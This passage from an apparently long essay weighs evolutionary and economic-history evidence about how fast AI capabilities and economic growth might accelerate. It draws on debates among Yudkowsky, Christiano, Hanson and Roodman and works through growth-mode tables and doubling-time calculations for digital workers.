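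Brains and culture may not be separate causes. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans living in zoos under similar conditions. The Sumatrans, which are more sociable in the wild, were better at solving problems. We would expect this if selection for learning from others also improves individual intelligence. Early human culture could have favoured better brains in the same way, and better brains could then have supported more culture. In that case, it may not make sense to assign each a separate share of the gain, because the effect of each depended on the other.

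### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual transition than Yudkowsky does, accepts that humans became powerful abruptly but disputes what this implies for AI. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he argues that chimpanzee evolution was not primarily selecting for technology, science or culture. A chimpanzee's life depends little on these abilities, so evolution could go millions of years without making simple changes that would have greatly improved them. When circumstances changed and they became more useful, evolution made the easy changes quickly. AI developers have been trying to build useful systems all along, so Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to grow more smoothly.

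Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight. The products have not improved, and a company that had cared about sales from the start would never have had such a jump.

There is a good reason why evolution might have neglected culture. Selection acts mostly on individuals, and language is no use to the only animal that has it. A speaker who shares useful knowledge helps others more than itself, and a listener has to worry about lies. Ngo is not fully convinced, because many animals do help one another, often starting with relatives, and language could have begun in the same way. He considers three explanations for why other species lack advanced culture, and gives rough probabilities for each being the most important:

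| Explanation | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful without near-human intelligence and social skills | 40% |
| Culture would be useful, but evolution does not select for it directly | 45% |
| Culture is too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% |

Only the explanation in the middle row supports Christiano. If culture becomes useful only above some level of general ability, a jump could happen even if someone is trying to avoid it, and AI might have similar thresholds.

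Yudkowsky answers that the jump is evidence about minds, whatever evolution was selecting for. Hominids evolved to chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the resulting brains turned out to be capable of building nuclear power plants. So at least one modest change to a brain greatly expands what it can do. Christiano could agree and still reply that AI developers, who are looking for such changes, will find them one at a time.

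That reply depends on developers looking in the right places. Ngo doubts that they always will, and notes that the field dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's critical book *Perceptrons*. Developers may also train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that it generalises, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, which learned by predicting text. An important ability could then go unselected for a long time, as culture did. In the discussion below *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a commenter objected that evolution neglected culture because it selected for other things, not because it selected badly. A physics student who later takes up abstract algebra may improve at it surprisingly fast, but only because the student was not studying it before. The commenter expected the usefulness of AI systems to grow continuously as long as developers judge systems by it, even if the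 developers are not very good at their jobs.

Christiano persuaded Alexander not to put too much weight on the comparison with chimpanzees. I think that is right when the comparison is about how abrupt the human transition was, because the abruptness depends on a gap between what evolution rewarded and what turned out to be powerful. Yudkowsky's argument about energy holds up better, because it concerns what evolution did reward.

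### AI systems that start with human culture

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they begin with much of the knowledge that culture took thousands of years to accumulate. On the cultural account, AI has therefore already received what made humans powerful. An ape that acquires culture goes from almost no accumulated knowledge to a growing store of it, a change that can happen only once.

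Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, develops this point in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothesised moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly grow much faster than its training can account for, as human abilities outran genetic evolution. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, and only slow genetic changes carried over to later generations. Culture let later generations use this learning, which Pope treats as a roughly billionfold untapped resource. He sees nothing similar in AI research. Developers train each new model from scratch, but each uses several times as much computation as the last. If the factor were ten, all earlier models together would have used only 11% as much as the newest one, so reusing their training perfectly would add little.

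This calculation covers training but not what AI systems work out while people use them. If millions of copies solve problems every day and their solutions disappear afterwards, some learning is wasted, much as it is in animals. Whether this is a large untapped resource depends on how much of what the systems learn is new.

The cultural account can also support the opposite forecast. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold for sharing knowledge. People pass on skills slowly and badly, through speech, books and years of practice, whereas AI systems might transfer a complete skill directly. If sharing knowledge made humans powerful, sharing it much better could produce another large gain.

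He also gives the counterargument that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little may matter more than going from a little to nearly perfect accumulation. A thousand people who keep 1% of what others discover could outdo a hundred million who keep nothing, but a thousand with perfect sharing might still lose to a hundred million who keep 1%. On the other hand, later improvements in copying could matter more, since raising accuracy from 90% to 99% makes a skill last ten times as long, while raising it from 0% to 50% only doubles its life. Writing already preserves many skills well, though, and perfect copying of those would mostly save time. We can't tell from the historical record which effect is larger.

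Humans have added to their culture for thousands of years without being able to redesign the brains that produce it. If Yudkowsky is right about brains, AI systems may still have more to gain, because they may be able to improve both. If Christiano is right, developers will make such improvements gradually, and we should see increasingly useful systems well before any that are far beyond human ability.

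### Selection effects and hard steps

Evolution is also limited as evidence because intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved in their own past, even if it almost never evolves. Where it doesn't evolve, there is no one to observe that it didn't. So the fact that natural selection produced human intelligence does not show that it was easy to produce.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this selection effect in 2012. According to Yudkowsky's account of their work, the size of the correction depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence, but the timing of events can reveal something about their difficulty. A useful concept here is the hard step, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes as an essential step that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

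Yudkowsky explains the idea with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks in order. Some of the locks take ten hours to open on average, and others take a hundred. Almost everyone fails, but for the few who succeed, the hundred-hour locks will have taken about as long as the ten-hour ones. A hundred-hour lock is ten times less likely to open in any given minute, but this is equally true of every minute, so the extra difficulty makes success rarer without making successful attempts slower. On average, each lock takes a successful lockpicker 50 minutes, and 50 minutes are left at the end.

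So evolution's hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, and a very short interval probably does not contain one. If there were five hard steps and Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years in total, the chance that a particular step would take seven million years or less, the time since our split from chimpanzees, is about 0.6%. The chance is about 4.5% for fifty million years, Yudkowsky's figure for the time since our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice. Yudkowsky concludes that evolution may have needed enormous luck to reach the intelligence of a mouse, but that the path from chimpanzees to humans was probably about as easy as it looks.

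This protects part of his argument from the selection effect, but it assumes that the wait began with a chimpanzee-like ape. Perhaps the decisive change could have happened in many kinds of animal, and it took hundreds of millions of years to happen in one. The wait would then have been long even though the change itself took a few million years. The tests on ravens make this somewhat more plausible, because they suggest that apes were not the only animals with a suitable starting point.

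*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) traces the model to a coincidence the physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983. Humans appeared about five billion years into the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution to the life of a star, so if intelligence usually evolved quickly, it should have appeared much earlier. Carter inferred that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than the time available, and that in the rare cases where it does evolve in time, it tends to appear late.

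With n hard steps, success comes on average after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the available time. One step gives 50%, which matched Carter's dates. According to later models, however, the Earth will probably become uninhabitable in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, long before the Sun dies. Humans therefore arrived after 70% to 80% of the available time, which fits three or four steps better than one. The five most popular candidates for these steps, according to Mills and colleagues, are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest, roughly as the model predicts.

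Mills and colleagues nevertheless doubt that any of these steps was hard. The main evidence is that each seems to have happened only once, and they give other explanations for this:

- **Lost evidence.** Other lineages may have made the same change and died out. Biologists long believed that complex cells had captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent parts only once. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and had they lived and died a billion years earlier, we would probably have no idea.
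- **Competition.** The first lineage to succeed may take the available resources and prevent latecomers from getting started.
- **A changed environment.** Life probably began without oxygen in the air. Once photosynthesis had filled the air with oxygen, life could not easily begin again.

Mills and colleagues also use the environment to explain why humans appeared late. They suggest that complex cells, animals and humans could live only after slow geological changes had made the planet suitable. They offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have disproved that model.

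Their alternative helps Yudkowsky in one respect, because it makes intelligence a more probable product of evolution and so eases the worry that we are generalising from extraordinary luck. But it also weakens his argument from the absence of rivals. If the first highly intelligent species keeps others out of its niche, or drives them to extinction as some researchers think our ancestors did to the Neanderthals, then humans would have no equals today even if the returns to intelligence had been falling steeply.

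## Economic growth as steps or as continuous acceleration

Economic growth became noticeable only long after brains had reached their modern size. World product, the value of everything people produce in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the first doublings perhaps took millennia, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020).

Hanson thinks the economic growth rate jumped with farming and again with industry, and was steady in between. Others think it rose continuously, with farming and industry as bumps along the way. If growth comes in steps, the rate should stay about the same until the next step, and the earlier steps may indicate how big that one will be. If growth accelerates continuously, it should be accelerating now, unless whatever was driving the acceleration has stopped.

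### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998, figures here from the May 2000 revision), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product over the last two million years. He expressed world product as the number of people it could support at subsistence level. For nearly all of the period, this number is close to the actual population because income per person barely changed.

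In a growth mode the economy doubles at a steady rate, and the simplest way to combine several modes is to add them up. All of them are present from the start, but a fast one can begin so small that nobody would notice it. A mode that starts at a millionth the size of the rest of the economy and doubles every 900 years needs 20 doublings, or 18,000 years, to catch up. Soon afterwards it makes up most of the economy, and the whole economy grows at its pace.

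Adding modes fits the data well, but only with an extra mode that doubles every 58 years and takes over in 1730. Hanson found this one hard to interpret, since it seems to do nothing except bridge the gap between farming and industry. He preferred a formula that lets each changeover be abrupt or gradual:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new modes. When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A large a makes the total follow whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is sharp, and an a close to 0 makes it very slow. The best fit had a at 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. With the growth of animal brains included as a reference for what came earlier, his modes are:

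| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings within the mode | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 9.2 by 2000 | 140-fold |

In the last row, 2020 is the midpoint of the change from farming to industry, which began long before then. The change is so gradual in this version of the model that the 15-year doubling time of Hanson's own day was a mixture of the two modes. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, the row's doubling time for industry alone. At the midpoint, growth should be the average of the two modes' rates, between 5% and 6% a year, and it should keep rising towards 12%. So far, growth has fallen well short of Hanson's preferred curve.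 The economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by 3.7% a year.

Hanson suggests that the economy may not have grown faster earlier because a new growth mode needs some minimum size, density or level of technology before it can start. To find out what was new about industry, he looked for things that were already growing at the industrial rate while the rest of the economy was not. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world product still took around a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that the new element was specialists sharing knowledge with others in their subject, whereas earlier knowledge had spread mostly from place to place, as seeds and artefacts.

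### How fast the next mode would be

Hanson's 2008 article for an engineering magazine, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, uses rounder numbers. The hunting population doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming economy every 900 years, and the industrial economy every 15 years. That makes the two jumps roughly 250-fold and 60-fold. If the next jump is of similar size, the calculation is short:

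- 15 years is about 5,480 days.
- Divided by 60, this is 91 days.
- Divided by 250, it is 22 days.

So the economy would double every three weeks to three months. The article gives a shorter range, from a week to a month, which would require jumps of about 780-fold and 180-fold. Hanson may have started from his preferred model's 6.3-year doubling time, since dividing that by 60 and 250 gives 38 and 9 days.

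His other forecasts vary more. In June 1998, in a short message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson expected a doubling time between one month and four years, beginning within the next 50 years or so. The later versions of his paper moved towards the fast end:

| Forecast | Next doubling time |
|---|---|
| June 1998 | One month to four years |
| May 2000, adding the modes | 18 days to four years |
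| May 2000, preferred formula | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| December 2000 | "Days, not years" |
| 2008 | A week to a month |

The two forecasts from May 2000 use the same data, and their curves fit it almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. They differ in how they treat the transition from farming to industry. When Hanson adds the growth modes together, the transition counts as a separate mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which splits the industrial revolution into two small jumps of about 15-fold and 4-fold. Another 15-fold jump would cut the doubling time to one year, and another 4-fold jump would cut it to four years. His preferred formula has no separate mode for the transition, so only large jumps remain. The choice of curve through the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries therefore determines whether the forecast has the world economy doubling every four years or every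 nine days.

Hanson called the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks a "remarkably precise estimate". The range is narrow because three past jumps happened to be similar in size, but one of those jumps is between two different quantities, the size of animal brains and the number of humans. Hanson was more careful in the abstract of December 2000, where he wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

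The size of the farming jump also depends heavily on when the hunting mode began. Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay from a forecasting contest, points out that the hunting mode may have started around 200,000 BC instead of two million BC, with a doubling time of about 10,000 years. The jump to farming would then have been about 11-fold, and another jump of that size would give a doubling time of 16 months.

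### When the next mode would begin

Hanson dates the next transition by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. By his 2008 count, the economy doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so a transition already seems overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the next mode would arrive around 2075. In the 2000 paper, he applies the same assumption to the added modes and gets 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier mode he uses.

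In the same month as his 50-year forecast, Hanson (1998) estimated a later date in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, based on the supply of and demand for investment. In his slow mode of growth, people's impatience to consume limits the returns on investment, while in the fast mode only the world's wealth limits how much it invests. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about 150 years.

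*Phase transitions and AGI* tries to be more explicit about how little two completed modes can tell us. Its method has four steps:

1. Assume that a mode has the same chance of ending in every doubling, but that this chance is unknown.
2. Start with a standard "uninformative" prior, a starting assumption meant to favour no particular value.
3. Update it on two modes that ended after 8.9 and 7.5 doublings.
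4. Update again on the fact that industry has lasted about ten doublings without ending.

Under these assumptions, the chance that the industrial mode lasts for more than x further doublings is

(26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

where 26.4 is the total number of doublings observed in all three modes. The chance of a transition within two doublings, or about 40 years at the essay's rate of one every 20 years, is 14%. The essay also gives a median of about seven more doublings, but this comes from a simpler calculation with a fixed 10% chance per doubling. The formula gives a median of about eleven, or more than two centuries.

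The result depends heavily on the distribution chosen in the first step. The essay also tries a Pareto distribution, which allows for a small number of extremely long modes. The same two observations then give about a 5% chance that the current mode ends within two doublings, and a median of about 175 more doublings. An economy that doubled 175 times would be about 10^52 times its present size, so the essay sensibly prefers the first version. That preference rests on a belief about physical limits, which can't be derived from the two observations.

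Raising the starting estimate of 14% to 50% would require evidence six times more likely to appear if a transition is less than two doublings away than if it is not. The essay, written in the early 2020s, found no evidence nearly that strong in the AI of the time. Someone writing today could use the same method but disagree about the evidence. The essay also estimated a roughly 65% chance that AI would cause the transition if one came within a century or so.

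One commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* objected to the word "phases", much as Yudkowsky had objected to Hanson's terms, arguing that there may just be two loosely related events. The essay's author replied that any forecast needs some model, and that assuming present growth will continue is a model too. That's fair, but it supports only a rough prior, and Hanson's estimate of a week or two is much more specific.

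### More people, more ideas

The other account of history starts with a cause. The economist Michael Kremer published the best-known version in 1993, building on work by Ronald Lee, and in its simplest form it needs two assumptions. The first is that each person has some chance of a useful idea that everybody can then use, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. The second comes from Malthus: when technology improves, people have more surviving children until income per person is back where it was, so the population grows in step with technology. Together they give

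dP/dt = kP²

where P is the population. This is the growth equation with r = 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

The argument depends on ideas being shareable in a way that other inputs are not. One farmer's use of a plot of land stops others from using it, but one farmer's use of a better way to rotate crops does not. In a plain-language summary for Open Philanthropy, the research funder where he worked, Roodman shows what this does to growth. He imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. In each generation, people add as many units to every stock as the economy was producing:

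| Generation | Each stock | Output | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4-fold |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 9-fold |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 49-fold |

In the first generation, doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. If technology stayed at one unit, output would only double each generation, which is ordinary exponential growth.

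Kremer tested the idea on estimates of world population going back a million years and, by Roodman's account, found that the growth rate rose with population to the power 1.22, which makes r about 2.2. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the joined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa, which had started with the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The theory predicts this order, but the four regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, so other explanations are possible.

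*Phase transitions and AGI* objects to Kremer's argument on the grounds that the industrial revolution began in Britain and the Netherlands, although China and India had far more people. But Kremer's argument concerns everyone who can share ideas, so it doesn't clearly predict which country in a connected world would industrialize first. The paper's stronger objection is that industry then took a very long time to reach China and India, whereas it should have arrived soon after Britain industrialized if ideas spread freely.

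### Fitting one accelerating curve

Roodman fitted a model to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 to see whether a single curve, allowing for random shocks, could describe the whole record. In the model, these shocks hit the economy continuously and affect everything that follows. For example, an early invention makes the economy larger, and a larger economy grows faster.

Roodman's estimate of r is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling therefore takes about 68% as long as the one before, and an economy ten times larger grows about 3.5 times as fast. If the equation were true, world product would reach infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never would is about one in 10^69. Roodman considers infinity impossible, and takes the projection as a sign that the human economy is unstable and may either surge or collapse. When he added natural resources that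 growth uses up, the explosion in his simulation turned into a crash.

Roodman's model appears to fit the data well over twelve thousand years, but it did worse on a stricter test. He fitted it to the data up to each date, then compared the next observation with its predictions. World product was higher than about 95% of the simulated paths in 1820 and above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, while four consecutive observations since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly and high values would not tend to follow one another. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, as we would expect from Hanson's account.

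The low values since 1990 also affect the projected date. In the simple growth equation, the time left before infinity is 1/((r − 1)g), where g is the current growth rate. For infinity to arrive in 2047, world product would have had to be growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. At the actual rate of 3.7%, the equation puts infinity about 50 years away, after the end of Roodman's range. This estimate is only approximate because the full model includes shocks and depreciation, but world product was already well below the curve when he drew it. A copy of the paper released in May 2026 still has the 2020 estimates.

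Hanson also tried continuously accelerating curves. The best one had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Comparing it with his own models is a little unfair, because they have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three. A commenter on the Metaculus essay argued that eight are enough to fit almost any pattern, and that models like Hanson's predict poorly when fitted to the data up to one date and tested on the next hundred years. Hanson's own results on this kind of test are mixed. With data only up to 1900, his added modes predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred formula predicted only 22-fold.

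The two accounts are also more similar than they look. In Hanson's table, world product doubled 8.9 times under hunting, and the growth rate then doubled about 7.9 times in the jump to farming. If that increase in the growth rate were spread evenly over the whole hunting era, it would match continuous growth with r at about 1.9. The jump from farming to industry gives a similar figure. Roodman notes that if such jumps continued, each after a similar amount of growth, world product in Hanson's model would also reach infinity in a finite time. The accounts differ on what happens between the jumps, and therefore on what to expect now.

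### How much the early figures can bear

Both models rely on numbers that nobody measured. Roodman's first data point, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, is an estimated population of four million multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. McEvedy and Jones, who compiled the population figures that most of these studies use, implied that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed the case for continuous acceleration, thinks such figures are too close to guesses to support it. Even taking them at face value, he found that the population data up to 1700 could not distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. His range for r was about 0.8 to 1.5. He also doubts that ideas drove most growth before industry. Farmers made one-time gains by clearing more land and spreading existing crops and animals, including maize and potatoes from the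 Americas, which allowed populations elsewhere to grow after 1500.

Paul Christiano, who defends continuous acceleration, replied with a calculation based on a few numbers. If the world economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over that earlier period, far more than any plausible estimate. So growth must have sped up between the start of farming and the start of industry. But he acknowledged that the argument is sensitive to the figure for AD 1. If that figure is too low and the economy only doubled by 1700, the same calculation gives growth of about 60-fold over the earlier period, which is plausible, so growth need not have accelerated.

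Roodman replied, correctly, that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether r is 2, as in Kremer's simplest model, although any value above 1 produces acceleration. The top of Garfinkel's range is close to Roodman's own estimate of 1.55, but the bottom is below 1, so the data before 1700 don't settle whether r is above 1.

Radiocarbon dating provides evidence of past population growth that doesn't depend on guesses about population size. More people leave behind more charcoal and bone, so the number of dated remains from each century roughly tracks population. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly used this method in 2016 and found that human populations grew at about 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years, doubling about every 1,700 years. Societies adopting farming grew no faster than foraging societies of the same period. Because populations in very different environments grew at the same rate, the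 researchers suggested that climate or human biology had determined that rate.

If forager populations doubled every 1,700 years, they grew only about half as fast as Hanson's farmers, which casts doubt on his largest jump, the 250-fold increase in growth rate from hunting to farming. His 224,000-year doubling time for hunters would then be an average over two million years that included ice ages, collapses and the evolution of the human body, and much of the jump would have happened before farming or without it. The result also counts against continuous acceleration, because it implies that the growth rate stayed steady for thousands of years while the population was rising.

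Other radiocarbon studies that Garfinkel collected show growth surging in particular regions, and often link the surges to the start of intensive agriculture. Christiano wondered whether the researchers had dated that start by looking for the surge. The radiocarbon method also has problems, since old remains decay and archaeologists dig more in some places than in others.

These doubts affect some uses of the long-run data more than others. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses a standard series for world product and reports that its overall conclusions do not seem sensitive to the population estimates before 10,000 BC. Hanson had complained about those estimates and replaced them with newer ones based on genetics. His forecast is sensitive to the estimates for that period because his hunting mode is based almost entirely on them.

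### Britain before and after 1800

The industrial revolution is a better test because the records are much better. If it was a step, British economic growth should have been slow and steady, then risen fairly quickly to a new steady rate. In the discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI*, a defender of continuous acceleration cited estimates that British economic growth averaged 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, and 2% from then until the early twentieth century. Growth later exceeded 3%.

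At 0.6% a year, an economy doubles in just over a century, already about eight times as fast as in Hanson's farming mode. Growth was also uneven within each period, and in 1781 itself it was closer to 1% than 2%. The essay dated the start of the transition to the seventeenth century, partly because income per person seemed to change course then. After seeing that total output had not changed course, its author agreed that these figures were evidence for a smoother model and described the picture as "less clear" than before.

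A strong argument against continuous acceleration is that income per person in Britain and the United States has grown at a roughly constant rate for two centuries. Roodman puts the American average at 1.7% a year since 1820. But British growth was less constant. Income per person rose from about £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, in comparable prices, so it grew about twice as fast in the second century as in the first. The growth rate should have risen more than this if growth accelerates continuously, and not at all if a step was completed by about 1800.

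Neither continuous acceleration nor a series of steps fits the whole history of economic growth. Growth rose more suddenly in the nineteenth century than Roodman's continuous model predicts, but Britain's economy changed too gradually for a clean step. Recent growth has been slower than either Roodman's model or Hanson's step model predicts.

### Why acceleration stopped

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and calculated, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

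Kremer's second assumption stopped holding in modern economies. For most of history, higher output meant more surviving children, but people then began to have fewer children as they became richer. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* dates this change to about 1880, although its timing varied widely between countries. The average number of births per woman worldwide was still 4.97 in the early 1950s but fell to 2.47 by the late 2010s. Roodman follows the economist Oded Galor in attributing much of the fall to technology itself, which made education more valuable and so led parents to have fewer children and invest more in each.

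When higher output stopped leading to population growth, the feedback loop between population and ideas broke. The theory predicts that growth should stop accelerating soon afterwards, which is roughly what happened. World economic growth has not risen since the 1960s, and Open Philanthropy describes it as roughly constant since about 1900.

This is the best evidence for the loop, because the theory explains both why the curve rose and why it bent. But it is only one event, and the timing fits loosely. Growth in income per person was already fairly steady in the United States while the world's population was still accelerating. American population growth then fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. The effect of fewer births may take time to appear, because countries can draw on ideas from abroad and put a larger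 share of their people into research.

A simpler version of the step model can also fit the slowdown. It treats industry as a mode in which the economy grows at about 3% a year. Growth reached that rate in the twentieth century and has stayed near it, as it should until the next mode begins. This describes recent decades better than Hanson's version, in which growth rises towards 12%, but it doesn't explain why growth settled at 3%.

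Modern growth may not even be exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) examines total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. It reports strong evidence, across countries and periods, that productivity rises by similar amounts over time, not by similar percentages. In the growth equation, this corresponds to r = 0, with each doubling taking twice as long as the one before. The result covers only productivity, and total output can grow faster when the labour force and capital stock are also growing. But if productivity behaves this way, today's economy won't accelerate into an explosion unless something changes.

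### The link that digital minds could restore

Open Philanthropy proposes that AI could be that change. If AI systems can replace people very effectively, in research as well as in production, more output can pay for more AI systems, which produce more ideas, which raise output again. This loop works the same way as the old one, except that it adds workers by building AI systems instead of raising children.

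Roodman's model makes it possible to see how much this one link matters. Let φ describe how existing technology affects further research. If φ is 0, research is as productive as ever. If it is negative, ideas are getting harder to find. At φ = −3, which Roodman derives from American data for 1930 to 2015, doubling the level of technology means that the same spending on research adds only an eighth as much. Let q be the combined share in production of the inputs that people can increase by spending output on them. Ignoring depreciation and smaller effects, technology in the long run grows according to

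dA/dt = kA^(1 + φ + q(1 − φ))

and growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is above 1, which requires

φ > −q/(1 − q)

In Roodman's illustrative economy, workers, skills and machines each have a share of 0.3, and natural resources, which are fixed, have the remaining 0.1. What happens depends on whether output can produce workers:

| Inputs that grow with output | q | Hyperbolic if φ is above | Result at φ = −3 |
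|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, skills and workers | 0.9 | −9 | Growth speeds up |
| Machines and skills only | 0.6 | −1.5 | Growth slows down unless the population rises for other reasons |

If more output leads to more workers, growth would accelerate even if ideas got harder to find much faster than they seem to. Without that feedback, the same difficulty is enough to stop the acceleration. The shares are only illustrative, but the result fits the broad history, in which growth accelerated while population rose with output and stopped accelerating after population no longer did.

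By the same formula, AI would have to raise q above three quarters if φ = −3. An AI system that makes each human researcher 20% more productive raises output once but leaves q unchanged. Systems that can do most of the work people do would raise q, because spending on them would increase the supply of labour. Hanson reaches a similar conclusion in IEEE Spectrum with a different argument. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so he thinks only something that replaces or greatly improves human labour could start a new mode.

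Of everything in the long-run record, this mechanism is the most likely to apply to digital minds. Hanson's figure of 22 to 91 days does not follow from it, because the pace of the new feedback loop would depend on how quickly output could be turned into more working minds and how much those minds could discover before something else limited them.

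## What copying digital minds would change

Factories can produce machines much faster than families can raise workers. Hanson writes in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories usually take a few weeks to a few months to double physical capital. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a human worker takes nine months to be born and then two to three decades to become productive. Extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so a workshop with ten people and ten lathes gains little from ten more lathes.

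Hanson concludes that because workers are scarce, today's economy has to grow mainly through innovation, which lets each worker produce more. Digital minds would remove this limit because factories can make the hardware they run on. An economy that doubled its hardware could double its workers and machines together, and so double its output. Economists call this an AK model because output equals a constant, A, times the amount of capital, K. Hanson thinks such an economy could plausibly double every month or so.

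Hanson prefers reproducible labour to an intelligence explosion as an explanation of the next growth mode. Feedback loops are easy to imagine (tutorial videos teach skills, some of which help people make better tutorial videos), but he counts only about five jumps in the growth rate in history. He therefore wants strong reasons before singling out the loop of intelligence improving itself. Reproducible labour only requires minds as good as ours. He also expects it to come first, which is less certain, since better software might arrive before the new factories.

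### Hanson's growth model

An older paper by Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, is deliberately more conservative. At first, machines that can do human jobs cost too much for anyone to build, and ordinary computers make human workers more productive. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy machine workers for as long as they pay for themselves. The supply of labour then depends on investment instead of births, and growth settles at

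g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The exponents α, β and γ give the importance of labour, of capital other than computers, and of computers. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, with technology improving by 1% a year, the human population growing by 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years. The first three rows below are his results, and the last two put other prices into the same formula:

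| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months |
| People keep a fifth of labour's role | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines can do every job, computer prices halve every 2.5 years | 37% | 23 months |
| Machines can do every job, computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |

A halving time of 2.5 years for the cost of computation is close to the actual trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that computation per dollar has doubled about that often since the early 2010s.

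If computer prices stopped falling, an unlimited supply of machine workers would raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3%. The increase is small because Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by 71%, whereas in the AK model it doubles output. Whether the economy doubles every month or every 16 years depends mostly on whether everything the workers need can multiply along with them.

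Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. Lowering the exponent for human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24, a 4% reduction, growth accelerated without limit. I would not put much weight on a result so sensitive to this exponent. Computers have probably taken over more than 4% of human work since he wrote the paper, and growth has not accelerated in anything like this way.

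### How fast a copied workforce could double

The doubling time can also be worked out from the cost of hardware. Suppose that a unit of hardware runs one digital worker and costs c. It earns e a year after paying for electricity, its owner reinvests a share s of those earnings, and a fraction d of all units wears out each year. The workforce then grows at a rate of

g = se/c − d

and doubles every 0.69/g years.

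For a rough value of c, Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one very large data centre, at New Carlisle in Indiana, at $35 billion. Its computing power is equivalent to about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so each H100-equivalent costs about $50,000. Nobody knows how much hardware a digital mind would need, but if it needed one such unit and a fifth of the units wore out each year, the results would be:

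| Earnings per unit per year | Share reinvested | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | 10 months |
| $50,000 | 100% | 10 months |
| $50,000 | 50% | 2.3 years |
| $20,000 | 50% | Never, since reinvestment only replaces worn-out units |

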